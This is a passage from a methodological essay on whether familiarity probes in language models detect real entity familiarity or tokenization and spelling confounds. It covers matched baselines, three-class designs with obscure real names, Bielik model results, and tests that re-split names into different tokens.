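|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | Original | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| Marathi | Matched for similarity | 0.908 | 0.796 |
| English | Original | 0.950 | 0.933 |
| English | Matched for similarity | 0.879 | 0.796 |

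In Marathi, the string baseline lost almost 14 points and the probe less than two. Their scores had been equal on the original pairs, so the probe could have been using only string similarity, but the activations evidently contained something more. This doesn't show what the original probe used, because the researchers retrained it and chose its layer again. The original probe may have relied on string similarity, and the retrained one on other information once string similarity stopped working.

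The matching was also far from complete. Gopal and colleagues found a negative pair within 0.05 of the positive pair's similarity for only 144 of 601 items, including just 25 of the 120 test items. For the rest, they used the closest pair available, so some difference in similarity remained. They also note that the probe could still be using finer spelling patterns or the familiarity of the names, which the five measures don't capture.

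None of these studies separates familiar from invented names, so they don't establish how much of that separation would remain after matching on tokens. A direct test would report the AUROC of the same familiarity probe before and after matching, along with a token baseline for both sets. If the probe fell to chance while enough names remained to detect a moderate effect, the original separation would have been an artifact.

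### Nonwords in psycholinguistics

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees strings of letters and decides as quickly as possible whether each is a real word. The experimenter wants the participant to look each string up in memory. If all the nonwords contain unusual letter combinations, the participant can answer by noticing those instead, and the experimenter learns little about memory from the response times.

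Generators such as Wuggy reduce the problem, but they don't guarantee that a particular list is free of cues. Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert, who developed Wuggy, proposed a test for such cues called LD1NN (lexical decision, one nearest neighbour). The algorithm takes the strings in the order of presentation, finds the earlier strings most similar to each one, and predicts "word" with a probability equal to the share of words among them. It has no dictionary, so if its predictions are better than chance, the form of the strings contains cues to which ones are words.

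Similarity is measured here by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Suppose a participant has already seen the familiar surname Nowak and the invented surnames Zelwicz and Torwicz. The next name, Melwicz, is one edit from Zelwicz, three from Torwicz and more than three from Nowak. Its nearest neighbour, Zelwicz, is invented, so the algorithm correctly predicts that Melwicz is invented too.

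A probing experiment does not present names in a sequence, so a researcher can compare each held-out name with all the training names. This comparison is a useful surface baseline for small lists because it has no weights to fit. It detects shared endings, shared templates and near-duplicates with a single rule.

The test can miss differences in how a language model tokenizes the names, because two names can have similar letters but different tokens. Suppose every invented name is a misspelling of a familiar one, as Emilee is of Emily. The nearest neighbour of each invented name is then usually the familiar original, so the algorithm misclassifies most of the invented names, and its poor accuracy might suggest that the lists are well matched. But if every familiar name is a single token and every invented name is two or more, token count alone separates the lists perfectly. Researchers should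 therefore repeat the test, counting edits to tokens instead of letters.

### Controlling for too much

Matching names more strictly may remove differences in familiarity along with the confound. This is a serious risk because corpus frequency affects both how the tokenizer splits a name and how much the model learns about the person. Whether it's safe to control for frequency depends on what the researcher counts.

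Matching names on the frequency of their tokens removes a tokenization cue but still allows one person to be more familiar to the model than another. Names matched on how often the training text mentions each person should be about equally familiar, because those mentions are what make a person familiar, so a familiarity probe should fail on them. Invented names cannot be matched to real ones in this way, because an invented name that occurred as often as Lewandowski's would no longer be unfamiliar.

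Statistical adjustment can do the same damage without any visible loss of data. Suppose a probe measures real familiarity and its scores have a correlation of 0.90 with the familiar label, while the number of mentions has a correlation of 0.95 with both the scores and the label. Because 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which is more than 0.90, the partial correlation between scores and label after adjusting for mentions is slightly below zero. A researcher who made this adjustment would wrongly conclude that the probe had found nothing.

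One of the properties that He and colleagues controlled for, the length of a token's output vector, could cause a milder form of this problem. The model learns this length during training, so it is not a property of the text. If learning about animals changed the length of the vectors for animal words, the control would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. This makes their positive result more conservative, but it would have made a negative result ambiguous.

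An imprecise control removes too little of the confound. Suppose that a probe's score measures only the rarity of the final token, which has a correlation of 0.87 with the familiarity label. The researcher can't count tokens in the model's training text and uses another corpus, whose counts have a correlation of 0.80 with the true rarity. If the errors in these counts are unrelated to the label, the counts have a correlation of 0.87 × 0.80 = 0.70 with it. Adjusting for them leaves a partial correlation of about 0.73 between the probe's score and the label. A probe that detects only token rarity would thus appear to carry much information beyond it. This is a reason to prefer exact controls, such as comparing names with the same token count or the same final token, wherever enough names are available.

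Strict matching on tokens also changes which people are in the experiment. Familiar names are most likely to remain if they have unusual surnames that split into several tokens, and the people with these names may be less famous than those who drop out. If the median number of mentions fell from 10,000 to 200 after matching, a lower AUROC could mean that the probe had lost the token cue, that the model was less familiar with the remaining people, or both. Researchers can check this by asking the model questions about the remaining people. If it still answers correctly, a large drop in the probe's score is more likely to reflect the loss of the token cue.

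Spelling, token count and familiarity can be hard to separate even when researchers change the text directly. Gopal and colleagues' model was much worse at recognizing the same person in Devanagari than in Latin script, and names in Devanagari have about three times as many tokens. The researchers tried five automatic methods of converting the names to Latin letters, which reduced the average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but accuracy did not reliably improve. It did improve when they used the Latin spellings people actually use, which the automatic methods had reproduced exactly for fewer than 5 percent of names. Shortening the token sequences was therefore not enough, and the conventional spelling probably helped because the model had seen it before. Had the researchers compared only the original Devanagari names with the conventional Latin ones, they could easily have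 attributed the improvement to token count.

Training can avoid this trade-off because it lets researchers choose which names become familiar. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study categories. They created eight entities with names from Wuggy, assigned them to a tree of categories, and gave entities in the same branch some shared properties. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these entities.

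Before this training, a clustering method could not recover the tree from the activations at each entity's last token. Afterwards, it recovered the tree perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly for Pythia 160M. The names and their tokens were the same before and after, so the tokens alone can't explain the change. Sobotka and colleagues also repeated each experiment three times with newly generated names and new assignments to the tree, which makes it unlikely that similar spellings happened to fall into the same category.

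To study familiarity, a researcher could invent a list of people, choose half of them at random, and continue the model's training on text about that half. Random choice makes the names in the two halves alike on average in token count, endings, spelling and every other property, including unmeasured ones. The two classes can then differ in how often the full names appear in training without differing systematically in their tokens, which matching can't achieve with real celebrities. A probe trained on activations from before the extra training would provide a baseline for chance differences between the halves.

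The result would apply to a rather artificial kind of familiarity. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, the facts came from 30 sentence templates and appeared in every batch for 5,000 training steps, whereas a famous athlete appears in many kinds of text throughout a model's training. What the models had learned about the categories also faded once the sentences stopped appearing in training. This design can show that a model can represent familiarity separately from tokenization, but a probe that separates Lewandowski from Lewandowicz in an existing model still needs its own controls.

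## Adding obscure real names as a third class

Researchers can test familiarity without invented names by comparing famous people with real people about whom the model can answer few questions. An obscure Polish athlete's name comes from the same stock of first names and surnames as a famous Polish athlete's. If a probe separates the two groups, it can't be detecting made-up names.

Keeping the invented names as a third class allows them to be compared with the obscure real names. The model should have almost no information about the people in either group, so a score that measures only familiarity should barely distinguish them. Any separation estimates how strongly something else, such as odd spelling, affects the score.

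For a single fixed score, two extreme explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | Score depends only on familiarity | Score depends only on whether the name looks invented |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and invented | High | High |
| Familiar and obscure real | High | 0.5 |
| Obscure real and invented | About 0.5 | High |

The usual two-class experiment covers only the top row, where the predictions agree. Tokenization could still confound the other rows, because famous names may also consist of more common tokens than obscure real ones.

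### Reading the activations at the end of the prompt

Brzezinka used the three-class design in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026. The study covers four Bielik models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, and four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 well-known, 42 obscure real and 42 invented names, so each model receives 504 prompts.

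All the main results come from the last token of the prompt. Prompts in the same domain end in the same words, so reading at this position removes direct cues from the name's own embedding, such as the difference in length that Galeone and colleagues found. Separation was nominally higher at the last token of the name, but Brzezinka considers that position too exposed to rare tokens.

Attention can still carry information about the name's tokens to the end of the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost any model weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation. So in principle, the last token's activation identifies every token in the name.

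However, a linear probe can't necessarily use a difference between activations. Even the method Nikolaou and colleagues developed to reconstruct a prompt needs the activations at every position, not just the last. Reading at the end of the prompt is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the token cues are gone. The probe could easily still detect token count, because each extra token in the name moves the end of the prompt one position later.

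The reading position also affects how to interpret differences between layers. In the Bielik models, the probe's AUROC rises sharply at 15 to 30 percent of the network's depth and then stays near its maximum. If a probe reads at the name itself, a rise like this is some evidence against a cue in the embedding of the name's final token. It is little evidence if the probe reads at the end of the prompt, because any information about the name, including its spelling, has to get there through attention.

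### Measuring how concentrated the activations are

Besides a linear probe, Brzezinka used two measures that require no training. Inside each layer's MLP, the model computes one number for each of several thousand neurons. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik v3 Small*, give 8,960 per layer for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If a_i is the value for neuron i, its share of the total activity is

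p_i = a_i² / (a_1² + a_2² + …)

The two measures summarize how evenly the activity is spread over the neurons:

inverse participation ratio = p_1² + p_2² + …

spectral entropy = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with values 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the summed squares are 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083, which give a ratio of 0.58 and an entropy of 0.84. Four equal values give a ratio of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39. A high ratio and a low entropy therefore mean that a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the Bielik models, unfamiliar names tend to produce more evenly spread activity than familiar ones.

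These formulas have no weights to fit, so they can't memorize a list of names. But Brzezinka used the labels to pick the better measure and the best layer. He also clipped each layer's largest values, choosing the most favourable of four cut-off settings he tried on the smallest model. With that setting, entropy separated familiar from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.890 to 0.910 for the other three.

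Spelling can also affect an untrained measure. If rare fragments activate many neurons weakly, an invented name will produce evenly spread activity whether or not the model represents familiarity.

### Results for the athletes

| Score | Familiar and invented | Familiar and obscure real | Obscure real and invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better concentration measure, 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Better concentration measure, 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
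| Better concentration measure, 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Better concentration measure, 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |
| Probe, all four models | 0.990–1.000 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.819–0.913 |
| Token count, 1.5B and 4.5B | 0.681 | 0.694 | 0.515 |
| Token count, 7B and 11B | 0.612 | 0.518 | 0.638 |

The concentration measures and the probe separate famous athletes from obscure real ones about as well as, or better than, they separate them from invented ones. Brzezinka considers this the strongest evidence that the signal tracks familiarity.

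He also notes that a pure familiarity signal should have stayed near 0.5 for obscure versus invented athletes, but the concentration measures reached 0.699 to 0.824. He attributes this to some remaining property of the invented names, perhaps their token statistics or their plausibility as Polish names, though he allows that the models may be partly familiar with the forms of real names. He treats these values as an upper bound on how much such cues contribute to the main result, and concludes that familiarity explains most of it, with a measurable lexical effect remaining.

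### Whether the classes have the right labels

This interpretation assumes that the obscure athletes are about as unfamiliar to the models as the invented ones. Srinivas and colleagues counted names in the training text, using samples of 1,000 real and invented names per type of fact. Brzezinka didn't do this, but his data on the models' answers indirectly support the assumption.

He sampled five answers about each athlete, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all five answers agree. For the 11-billion-parameter model, the average entropy was 0.26 for famous athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones. In all four models, answers about obscure athletes varied more than answers about invented ones, so there is no sign that the models know the obscure athletes better.

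It's less clear that the famous athletes are familiar to the smaller models. Under a strict judge, the four models, in order of size, gave fully correct answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. The smallest model's probe still separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.991. Brzezinka infers that recognizing a person and knowing facts about them are separate abilities, and that recognition needs only a small model. This is plausible, but a cue in the names would also produce near-perfect separation at every size, because all four models receive the same names.

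A comparison with Google's Gemma 4 makes a purely lexical explanation less likely. Brzezinka ran the same prompts on two Gemma models, whose concentration measures separated familiar from invented names with average AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.91. Gemma did about as well as Bielik on cities and writers, but reached only 0.66 to 0.87 on athletes and musicians, whose famous members are known mostly in Poland. If spelling were enough, Gemma should have separated the names in these groups too. However, its tokenizer splits the names differently, so weaker token cues could also explain the lower scores.

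The larger Gemma model's refusals also provide a check on the obscure class. The model refused to answer in all five samples for 28 obscure athletes, 24 invented ones and 7 famous ones.

### How much of the result the residue could explain

The comparison between obscure and invented athletes is hard to interpret against Brzezinka's benchmark of 0.5. Each figure is the best result from two measures and many layers, so it would be above 0.5 by chance. In his permutation test on familiar and invented athletes, shuffled labels gave an average of around 0.65, and a 95th percentile of 0.701 to 0.715 for the concentration measures.

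The obscure and invented classes are the same size, so a similar floor should apply to them. By that standard, the smallest model's 0.699 is no better than a high result from chance, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model's 0.741 is only slightly above the floor. The two larger models clearly exceed it, and the probes exceed their own floor in all four models. There is a residue, but the concentration measures show it convincingly only in the two larger models.

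Calling the residue an upper bound is a more serious problem, because the residue is one only if invented names differ from famous names in their surface properties no more than they differ from obscure ones. That condition fails in the two smaller models, where the names of obscure and invented athletes have nearly the same token counts (0.515), but both groups differ from the famous athletes (0.694 and 0.681).

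Suppose every famous name has three tokens and every obscure or invented name has four. A score that only counts tokens would separate famous athletes perfectly from both other groups and have an AUROC of 0.5 for obscure versus invented athletes. In the three-class design, this score would seem to measure only familiarity. The design can show that a score doesn't only detect invention, but it needs a token baseline for each comparison to rule out a tokenization confound.

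Token count alone is far too weak to explain the results. Its AUROC is 0.694, compared with the 0.989 and 0.994 that the concentration measures reached for famous and obscure athletes in the smaller models. A combination of token count, token frequency and endings might come closer, but Brzezinka reports no such baseline.

The best concentration measure also came from a different layer in each comparison. For the largest model, it came from layer 35 for familiar and invented athletes, layer 24 for familiar and obscure ones, and layer 47 for obscure and invented ones. The residue at layer 47 may therefore have little to do with the main result at layer 35. A more direct test would be to train a probe on familiar and invented names, then use it to score the obscure names without retraining. They should score like the invented names if the probe measures familiarity, and like the familiar ones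 if it measures how natural a name looks.

### What the second tokenizer shows

The four models use two tokenizers. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues gave the 1.5- and 4.5-billion-parameter models APT4, which they had trained mainly on Polish. The 11-billion-parameter model keeps the Mistral 7B tokenizer, according to its technical report, *Bielik 11B v3* (2026). The 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers derived from the 11-billion-parameter model, uses the same tokenizer.

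Both vocabularies have about 32,000 tokens, but on the preamble to the Polish constitution, APT4 uses 1.62 tokens per word and the Mistral tokenizer uses 3.22. APT4 has more long tokens for common Polish strings, which probably explains why token count partly separates famous from obscure athletes under APT4 (0.694) but not under the Mistral tokenizer (0.518).

Famous and obscure athletes' names have almost indistinguishable token counts in the 7- and 11-billion-parameter models, yet the concentration measures separate the two groups with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.971. Token count alone therefore does not explain the separation.

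Adding obscure real names doesn't answer objections about which tokens the names contain. If famous surnames end in more common fragments than obscure ones, information about the ending could reach the end of the prompt even when the token counts match. Researchers could limit this explanation by counting shared endings, because a score that depends only on the final token gives the same value to all names that share it. If 10 famous and 10 obscure surnames ended in the token "ski", 100 of the 1,764 pairs would be ties, and the AUROC of such a score could not exceed 1 − 50/1,764, or about 0.97. An AUROC of 1.000 on that list would require other information. This limit would not apply to a score based on all of a name's tokens. Polish surnames share many endings, so some overlap is likely, but Brzezinka doesn't report how much there is.

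The tokenizer might also explain some of the residue. For obscure and invented athletes, the concentration measures reached 0.699 and 0.741 in the models with APT4, where token count is near chance. They reached 0.824 and 0.806 in the models with the Mistral tokenizer, where token count reaches 0.638. But the models with the Mistral tokenizer are larger, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.585 to 0.808 for the smallest model and 0.701 to 0.897 for the largest).

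A follow-up experiment could separate the effects of model size and tokenizer. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues released versions of the 7- and 11-billion-parameter models that have the same architecture but use APT4 (*Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization*, 2026). The tokenizer would be the more likely cause if the residue in these versions fell to about 0.7, and model size if it stayed near 0.8. The developers also trained the new versions on another 20 billion tokens, so the cause of a small change would be hard to identify.

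### Writers, musicians and cities

| Domain | Better concentration measure | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.946–0.984 | 0.990–1.000 |
| Writers | 0.946–0.978 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Musicians | 0.951–0.984 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Cities | 0.991–1.000 | 1.000 |

These ranges are for familiar versus invented names across the four models. In the three domains other than athletes, token count alone scored 0.49 to 0.64, so token counts were matched at least as closely as for the athletes. Across all four domains, the concentration measures scored 0.96 to 1.00 for familiar versus obscure real names and 0.65 to 0.82 for obscure real versus invented names.

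The result also holds for writers and musicians, so it doesn't depend on an unusual list of athletes, and it holds where token count is a weaker cue. But these domains don't independently test every lexical cue, because the same author assembled all the lists, and invented Polish surnames may have similar endings whether they belong to writers or athletes. A probe that relied on those endings could also transfer well between domains, so the probes' good transfer doesn't rule out a confound.

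Cities have the highest scores but provide the weakest evidence. A few of the famous ones are single tokens with no possible invented counterpart. Their prompts also use "what is" instead of "who is", and in the 7-billion-parameter model a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.637 on athletes. When Brzezinka used the same question for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated the cities almost perfectly. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore depend strongly on the question's wording as well as on the name.

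These comparisons have only 42 names per class. The preprint gives a 95 percent interval of 1.000 to 1.000 for separating famous from obscure athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model, but this greatly understates the uncertainty. Brzezinka computed it by resampling the same names, and if the original names separate perfectly, so does every resample. Even if a cut-off fixed in advance had classified all 42 obscure athletes correctly, it could still misclassify up to about 7 percent of similar athletes, at 95 percent confidence.

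### From three classes to ten levels of popularity

A later preprint from the same month, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), replaced the two classes of real names with a continuous range of popularity. For each of the same four domains, Brzezinka collected 300 real names, divided into ten groups by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 60 invented ones. He chose the invented names so that token count would be a poor guide to whether a name was real, and it reached only 0.50 to 0.57 under the two Bielik tokenizers.

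Matching token count didn't remove all the surface cues. A classifier based on short letter sequences separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. Probes on the largest model of each of four families reached 0.859 to 0.934, with Bielik the highest. They were 0.07 to 0.15 above the spelling baseline, a much smaller margin than their lead over chance (0.5). Brzezinka acknowledges that he didn't control for letter sequences or for how common the parts of the names are, so these could also explain some of the remaining margin.

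Brzezinka also came close to testing directly where obscure names fall, by training probes to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names and then scoring all ten popularity groups. In Bielik's 11-billion-parameter model, scores rose across the whole popularity range, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between scores and page views among real names. In the largest Gemma and Qwen models, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11. Those probes gave obscure and popular names similar scores but separated both from invented names.

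The Gemma and Qwen probes score almost all real names alike, as one would expect if they detected natural-looking names. Their results are therefore weak evidence for familiarity, even though their AUROCs for real and invented names are 0.871 and 0.859. The Bielik probe is harder to explain this way, because its scores for real names also vary with popularity. But popular names may contain tokens that are more common, and Brzezinka doesn't report the correlation between score and popularity after adjusting for token frequency.

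In another family of Polish models, he can at least rule out that the tokens alone produce the correlation. PLLuM's developers made its 8- and 12-billion-parameter versions by training Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo further on Polish text, without changing the tokenizers. The correlation with page views rose from 0.193 to 0.359 in the smaller model and from 0.102 to 0.277 in the larger one, although each name had the same tokens before and after. The Polish text mentions popular people more often, which would make them more familiar to the model. It also contains the common parts of Polish names more often, so the probe could have improved by reading how common those parts are. Comparing popular and obscure names with equally common parts, before and after the extra training, would help distinguish these explanations.

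## Splitting the same name differently and tracing the score to its tokens

The tokenizer gives every name a single usual split, so a popular name and an obscure one always differ in their tokens as well as in how familiar they are. To separate the effect of the tokens from that of familiarity, the researcher splits the same name into different tokens, feeds them to the model, and checks whether the probe's score changes.

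### Forcing a familiar name into fragments

The small vocabulary built earlier from four names contains single characters plus Em, ly, Emi and Emily. Its tokenizer always turns Emily into one token, but the vocabulary allows six other splits.

| Split | Token count | Final token |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 1 | Emily |
| Emi, ly | 2 | ly |
| Em, i, ly | 3 | ly |
| Emi, l, y | 3 | y |
| E, m, i, ly | 4 | ly |
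| Em, i, l, y | 4 | y |
| E, m, i, l, y | 5 | y |

These splits let a researcher vary the token count and the final token separately. Three of them end in the token "ly" but have two, three and four tokens respectively. The two splits with three tokens have different final tokens, "ly" and "y".

A test on a familiar name could go as follows:

1. Train the probe on names with their usual splits and then leave it unchanged.
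2. Choose several other splits for each familiar name in the test set. Keep the rest of the prompt the same, and keep the space before the name attached to its first fragment.
3. Check that the new tokens decode to exactly the original text, then pass them to the model directly. If the software converts them back to text on the way, the tokenizer restores the usual split.
4. Record the activation at the same layer and reading position as before, and compute the probe's score.
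5. Ask the model a question about the person, using the same split.

| Score after re-splitting | Answers about the person | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Still correct | The score follows the name, not the tokens the model received |
| Falls to the level of invented names | Still correct | The score depends on the split |
| Falls to the level of invented names | Now wrong | The model may no longer recognize the name, so the probe remains untested |
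| Stays high | Now wrong | The probe detects something that survives without the facts, such as partial recognition or spelling |

The second explanation is less secure than it looks, because re-splitting changes more than the cue under study.

### Splits that are rare in training

A model learns from text that its tokenizer has split in the usual way, so it has hardly ever processed an unusual split of "Lewandowski", just as it has hardly ever processed an invented name. If the score falls, the probe may have lost its token cue, the model may have failed to recognize the footballer, or the activation may have shifted because the input is unfamiliar.

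Models often still recognize a name when it is split into different tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with every prompt re-split, either at random into finer pieces or into single characters. The TriviaQA results are probably the most relevant to names.

| Model | Performance kept on average, random split (%) | Performance kept on average, characters (%) | TriviaQA score: usual, random, characters |
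|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 | 70.0, 69.0, 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 | 76.6, 66.8, 63.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 70.0, 47.8, 35.2 |

Splitting only the name would probably do less damage than splitting the whole prompt. But models differ a lot, and finer splits generally did more harm, so a researcher can't assume that a particular model still recognizes a particular name.

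Unlike instruction-tuned models, base models produced garbled text such as "haviin gauests" when Zheng and colleagues split instructions into characters. At best, 32 percent of the words they produced were among the 10,000 most common in English. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example instructions and responses. The improvement seems to depend on marking the instruction and the response as separate turns. In a small Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned, the share of common words was 79 percent with the markers and 7 percent without them.

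The base models seem to recognize re-split words despite their garbled output. When asked to repeat a re-split word and correct any typos, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 percent. However, both were close to chance (48.2 and 55.8 percent) at distinguishing correctly spelled but re-split words from real misspellings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat re-split text as misspelled. The base model then continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the instruction looks like.

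This complicates a test of familiarity because if a re-split "Lewandowski" resembles a misspelling inside the model, its activation may move toward that of "Lewandowicz" even though the model can still identify the person. Free-form answers are also a poor check of recognition for a base model. Comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect answer would be fairer.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far activations at the last token move when coding prompts are split differently. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the usual split from the activation for each alternative, then computed the average shift and how much individual shifts varied around it.

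Both quantities generally shrank substantially during training but didn't disappear. In the final layer, however, the average shift grew. That layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, so rescaling may explain part of the growth. A persistent average shift moves re-split inputs in a common direction. If a probe has some weight along that direction, re-splitting raises or lowers all its scores together, even if the probe doesn't use the cue under study. The prompts were code and the researchers re-split them throughout, so re-splitting a single name could cause a much smaller shift.

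Jain and colleagues describe re-splitting as an unusually clean change because the text stays exactly the same. Even so, in a coding test on the instruction-tuned model, re-split prompts led to correct programs less often than prompts with typos did. Re-splitting also usually increases the number of tokens in the prompt, which moves the last token to a later position.

Whether a model recalls a particular fact can also depend on the split. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that facts developers had edited or removed came back under 38.6 percent of alternative splits on average. Even an unedited Llama 3 model, when asked questions about real authors that it had answered correctly with the usual split, was correct under only 70.1 percent of random re-splits.

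### Re-splitting both classes

These findings call for two controls: re-splitting the familiar and invented names equally, and checking that the model still recognizes the familiar ones. The earlier model of a confounded probe helps to explain why both are necessary. Its score contained a part for familiarity, c(w·u), and a part for common tokens, t(w·v). Re-splitting adds a third part:

score = c(w·u) + t(w·v) + s(w·q) + the rest

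Here s is 1 for a re-split name and 0 otherwise, and q is the direction in which an unusual split pushes the activation. Suppose familiarity adds 1 to the score, common tokens add 2, and an unusual split subtracts 1.5. Suppose also that re-splitting gives the familiar names endings as rare as those of the invented ones.

| Class | Usual split | Re-split |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | −0.5 |
| Invented | 0 | −1.5 |

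A researcher who re-split only the familiar names would compare −0.5 with 0. The familiar names would rank below the invented ones, and the researcher might conclude that familiarity doesn't affect the probe's score. With both classes re-split, the gap is 1, which is exactly familiarity's contribution. The gap was 3 with the usual splits, so two thirds of it came from the tokens. AUROC wouldn't show this in such a simple example, because it is 1.0 both before and after re-splitting, so the size of the gap is worth reporting too.

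After re-splitting, the two classes should have similar token counts and similarly common final tokens. Applying the same procedure to both doesn't guarantee this, since invented names often start with more tokens. Splitting every name into single characters largely achieves it, because every name then ends in a one-letter token and its token count depends only on its length. But models handle this split worst. Joining an invented name into fewer, more common tokens is rarely possible because the vocabulary usually lacks them.

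The recognition check matters even for a perfect probe. Suppose a probe measures only familiarity, and the model recognizes 70 percent of the re-split familiar names. The other 30 percent score like invented names, so each has an even chance of outscoring an invented name. The AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, although the probe doesn't respond to the tokens directly. If the researcher keeps only the cases where the model still answers correctly, the AUROC returns to 1.0.

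Dropping the failures will tend to leave cases with milder splits and more famous people, so the researcher should apply equally mild splits to the invented names and report how many cases remain. The check also requires questions the model can answer with the usual splits. The smallest Bielik model gave no fully correct answers about Brzezinka's 42 famous athletes with those splits, so a test on it would need easier questions, such as choosing the athlete's sport from a list.

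### Recovered tokens and the choice of layer

A model may recognize a name later in the network when the name is split in an unusual way. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models questions split into single characters. They compared each activation with the model's input embeddings and measured what share of the text's usual tokens appeared among the five closest matches at any position. At the best layer, this share was 96 to 97 percent for Gemma-2-9B, 51 to 55 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 56 to 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

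Gemma recovered most of the tokens in its early layers. Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the rest only in its middle to late layers. A familiarity probe at an early layer of a model like Llama could give a re-split name a low score because the model has not yet assembled the name from its tokens, so the comparison should cover many layers.

The recovered tokens seem to matter to the model's answers. Accuracy dropped when Yang and colleagues removed the components for these tokens from the early layers, but removing them from later layers did little harm. They also blocked early-layer attention between characters that normally form one token, which reduced both recovery and accuracy. But the recovery score is a poor guide to robustness across models. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama, yet with character input it lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama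 lost 31 to 36.

Recovery also weakens the evidence from an unchanged score, the most favourable outcome of a re-splitting test. If the model rebuilds the usual tokens internally, a probe that detects rare endings may find them again in the middle layers. Both classes would then keep their scores even though the probe still relied on tokenization. An unchanged score rules out a direct effect of the tokens the model received, but ruling out an effect of the tokens it reconstructed still requires names matched on their usual tokens. Yang and colleagues used ordinary questions, so it's unclear whether models recover the rare fragments of invented names as readily as common words.

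A limited search found no published study that applied re-splitting to a familiarity probe. The closest evidence comes from Gopal and colleagues, who tried to predict which pairs of names a model would match in Latin script but not in Devanagari, where names split into more tokens. Surface features alone gave an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.60. Adding activations that encode whether the two names belong to the same person raised it to between 0.86 and 0.96. Gemma and Llama split Devanagari less finely than Qwen does, yet their results depended on the script too. This suggests that splitting was not the main cause of the failures, but the characters changed along with the tokens, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the split.

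### Tracing the score of a relation probe

Re-splitting a name shows how the probe's score changes with the tokenization. A complementary check keeps the original split and traces the score back to the tokens or features that produced it. If the probe reads at the end of the name, the simplest version is to measure how well the embedding term, w·e(final token), separates the two classes by itself and how much the full score depends on it.

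For a probe that reads at the end of a prompt, the information about the name has to arrive through attention. The output of each attention head is a sum over earlier tokens, and a linear probe preserves this sum:

score = b + sum over heads h and tokens j of A_h(j) × (w_h·z_h(j))

Here A_h(j) is head h's attention to token j, z_h(j) is the vector the head copies from that token, and w_h contains the probe's weights for that head. Each token therefore has its own share of the score. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) used this decomposition to investigate whether probes for relations such as "child" or "crosses" respond to characteristic words.

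They had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters fill in missing names in sentences, and read the activations just before each model produced the second name. Each probe had to choose among 16 relations after training on five examples of each. The average F1 score was 67 to 72 percent, but scores varied greatly between relations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 99 percent for "constellation" and 40 percent for "part of". Probes tended to be more precise for relations whose examples shared more vocabulary, so the probes may have been using lexical cues.

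In a sentence about a bridge across a river, the tokens with the largest shares included "crosses", which expresses the relation, and "bridge", which merely tends to occur with it. To test how common the second kind of cue was, Popovič and Färber scored each token by how characteristic it was of the predicted relation in the training examples. They then compared these scores with the tokens' shares of the probe's score:

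- The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 to 0.115.
- Characteristic tokens received 47.5 to 49.1 percent of the positive share.
- In 5.3 to 7.7 percent of the probe's errors, the two aligned strongly enough to suggest a lexical shortcut.

Popovič and Färber conclude that the probes use lexical cues but don't mainly rely on them. The low correlation supports this, though five examples per relation give only a rough idea of which words are characteristic. The figure for errors is weaker evidence because it leaves out correct predictions, where a shortcut that works in the dataset would have most of its influence. A familiarity probe that relied entirely on rare endings, for example, might make no errors.

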